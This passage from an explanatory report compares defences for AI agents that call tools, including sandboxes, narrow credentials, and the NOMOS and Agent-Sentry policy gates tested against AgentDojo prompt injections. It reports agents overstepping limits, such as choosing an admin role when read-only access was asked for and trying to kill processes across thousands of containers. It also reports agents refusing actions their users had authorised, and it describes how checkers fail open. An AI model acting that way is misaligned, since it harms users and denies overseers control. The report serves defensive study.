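| Typed tools instead of a shell | Narrow parameters and accurate descriptions | Anything nobody has written a tool for |
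| Refusal of unparseable input | Refusing on every path, including errors | Complicated but harmless commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | Correct configuration | Tasks that need the network or other machines |
| Narrow credentials | Separate permissions for separate tasks | Tasks that turn out to need more access |
| Checks on where values came from | A reliable record of sources | Tasks whose targets the agent finds by reading |

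Typed tools remove shell syntax and let a checker compare labelled values. The program still has to verify that the model chose a tool it was offered. In tests by Weng and colleagues, an agent called JARVIS picked a tool outside its permitted set in all five runs, with no attacker involved. A tool's description can also be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before calling a tool marked as destructive, but this depends on the tool's developer marking it correctly. Replacing the shell entirely takes a lot of work for open-ended tasks, because developers would have to anticipate every operation.

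Refusing unparseable input is less of a problem for an agent than for a person, because the agent can often rewrite a complicated line as several plain ones. Designers can therefore use a stricter parser. The system must also refuse a command when the checker itself fails. Gemini CLI has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that it allowed the call if the model's reply was empty, could not be parsed or never arrived. Codex's automated reviewer blocks the action in such cases. Strict parsing does not stop a well-formed command that has a forbidden effect.

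A sandbox suits an agent that writes varied commands, because it limits what the commands can do however they are worded. On a user's own machine, Codex's sandbox normally limits writing to the project and temporary directories, keeps Codex's settings in the project read-only, and blocks the network. With these limits, Codex can skip many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

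Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Requests to leave the sandbox then go to a person or an automated reviewer. Inside the sandbox, the agent can still do any harm the rules permit, such as sending data to an allowed website. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

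Narrow credentials limit the damage when other defences fail. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available only during setup and are removed before the agent starts. The evidence for this defence comes mostly from incidents, such as the deleted database, rather than controlled tests. Setting permissions for each task takes work, and agents may get them wrong when they do it themselves. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only billing access and chose a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. A credential that the task needs can also still be misused.

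OpenAI (2026) describes combining several of these layers for its own staff: a sandbox, a list of approved network destinations, credentials in the operating system's secure store, and command rules. It gives no figures for how often each one prevented harm.

Checking where a value came from can expose a problem that the command text doesn't show. If a user asks an agent to make a payment and gives the account number, the payment is probably legitimate. If the agent read the number in an email, the number may be part of a prompt injection, but the call looks the same. NOMOS and Agent-Sentry, two systems from 2026, use the source of a value in different ways.

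### NOMOS

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compile a written policy into a gate that checks each tool call without consulting a language model:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and only rules that most of the attempts agree on can survive.
3. A program repairs or rejects candidates that could not work.
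4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with its original clause.

While the agent works, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's claim that the user has approved something has no effect.

The verification in the third step proved necessary. One policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. But the checks don't establish that a rule matches its clause. One final rule blocked cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allowed.

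In simulated customer service without attackers, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, with no significant loss of completed tasks.

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the material an agent reads:

| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with the gate |
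|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The loss of useful work is small for travel and banking, where it could be due to chance, but severe for Slack. The loss depends mainly on how often a legitimate task involves the agent acting on something it found by reading. The rules block many of these actions because the user never named the target.

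For comparison, a defence that gives the agent only the tools a task seems to need cut the success rate of banking attacks to 11.8%, but the task completion rate also fell to 58.3%.

The zero for banking means no payment reached the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent still made an injected payment to someone already in the user's transaction history, which the policy permits. Yu and colleagues wrote the policies for these tests themselves and used a fairly small open-weight model. A second, larger model gave similar security results.

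### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, learn what legitimate use looks like from earlier runs instead of starting with a written policy. Their system has three layers:

1. A classifier examines the sequence of calls and the source of each argument. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
2. An allowlist holds sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, from earlier legitimate runs. It lets a call through if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
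3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request.

The main results are that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. For those figures, Sequeira and colleagues fitted the rules and the allowlist to the same runs that they used for the test. With separate data, it blocked nearly as many attacks but interrupted much more legitimate work:

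| Classifier | Runs used to fit it | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The test runs themselves | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules | Other runs of the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Rules | A different benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Machine learning | Mostly other runs of the same benchmarks | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Machine learning | A different benchmark | 90.9% | 64.4% |

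On a larger benchmark built by Sequeira and colleagues, the machine-learning version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs that it had not seen. More of the requests in this benchmark name the recipient or account directly. Many requests in the older benchmarks tell the agent to take everything from a file, a type of task that NOMOS also handles badly. Which figures are more realistic depends on how people phrase their requests.

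A deeper weakness is that Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to identify where each value came from, and a prompt injection may already have influenced that model. Agent-Sentry checks some of these attributions against the source text, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the reliance on the model without eliminating it. The rule-based classifier also allows any call that matches no rule, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults. The tests replayed recorded runs, so neither the agent nor an attacker could adapt to a refusal.

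NOMOS's utility figures are based on tasks completed in live runs, while Agent-Sentry's are based on recorded runs that it would not have interrupted, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a solver that checks the policies before deployment. A language model still judges whether an argument came from an untrusted source, so the solver's guarantee holds only if that judgement is right.

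### Protection against accidents and false confidence

The case for filters is strongest when nobody is attacking. In the NOMOS customer-service tests, which had no attacker, the gate prevented most policy violations. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

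Critics worry about how people behave once they believe a filter is protecting them. Baracaldo warns that some new methods of enforcing policy "may generate a false sense of security". *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes how Gemini CLI showed fourteen deny rules as active, yet the agent deleted a local code branch twice. It also describes agents blocking actions that the user had explicitly authorized. In both kinds of case, users could not see which control determined whether an action was allowed.

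A filter that stops most accidental deletions reduces harm as long as its owner keeps the backups, sandbox and narrow credentials they would have had without it, but it can increase harm if the owner drops one of these because the filter seems sufficient. None of these studies measured how often owners do this.
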